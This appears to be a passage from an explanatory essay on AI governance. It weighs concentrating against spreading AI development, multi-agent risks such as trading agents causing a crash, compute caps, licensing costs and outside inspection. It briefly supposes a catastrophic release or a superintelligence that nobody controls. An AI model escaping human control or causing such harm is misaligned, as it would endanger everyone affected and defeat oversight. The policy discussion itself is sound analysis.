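Aligning each AI with its own user still leaves conflicts between users. Two trading agents could each obey its owner perfectly and still cause a market crash together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* notes that most groups of agents today work for a single person or organisation, but that agents working for different ones are starting to share digital systems. Safety tests on one model at a time would miss many of the problems this could cause.

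### Concentrate AI or spread it?

The two pictures can call for opposite policies. Having few developers reduces the pressure to cut corners and leaves fewer places where something can go wrong. If each developer independently had a 2 per cent chance of releasing a catastrophic AI, the chance of at least one such release would be 2 per cent with one developer, 18 per cent with ten and 64 per cent with fifty. But whoever controlled the only advanced AI might be able to dominate everyone else. Having many developers reduces that danger, and if their AIs could contain one bad AI, a single bad release would no longer be a catastrophe.

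The policy proposals of 2025 and 2026 combine these aims in different ways. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open-weight models and called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls. The plan would spread models widely but keep much of the computing power in the United States and friendly countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines its plan for deterrence between great powers with measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue groups.

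Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and suggested banning anyone from having more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This would stop a race by giving an international authority power over everyone's computing, so Mark Miller worries that a ban could itself lead to a singleton. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that an authority run by people is far less dangerous than a superintelligence that nobody controls.

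Safety rules can also concentrate the industry without anyone intending it. A $5 million licence would take 0.05 per cent of a year's revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but half from one that earns $10 million. Governments could reduce this effect by paying for safety tests or exempting systems too weak to be dangerous.

Deliberately spreading AI has its own difficulties. A reader in *Superintelligence 17* suggested that a careful group might make many copies of a nearly finished superintelligence, so that they would compete and perhaps learn tolerance. But copies share the same faults, so a government that wanted AIs to check each other effectively would need separately developed models, and would have to accept that some of their owners might be careless.

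Both kinds of policy can be hard to reverse. Developers can't recall open-weight models, and a government or company with sole control of the best AI might refuse to give it up. Governments that are unsure which danger is greater could keep several developers in business, require outside inspection of each, and restrict the release of only those models that fail tests for the most serious harms. The inspectors would need to be independent enough to report on a government's own AI projects as well as private ones.
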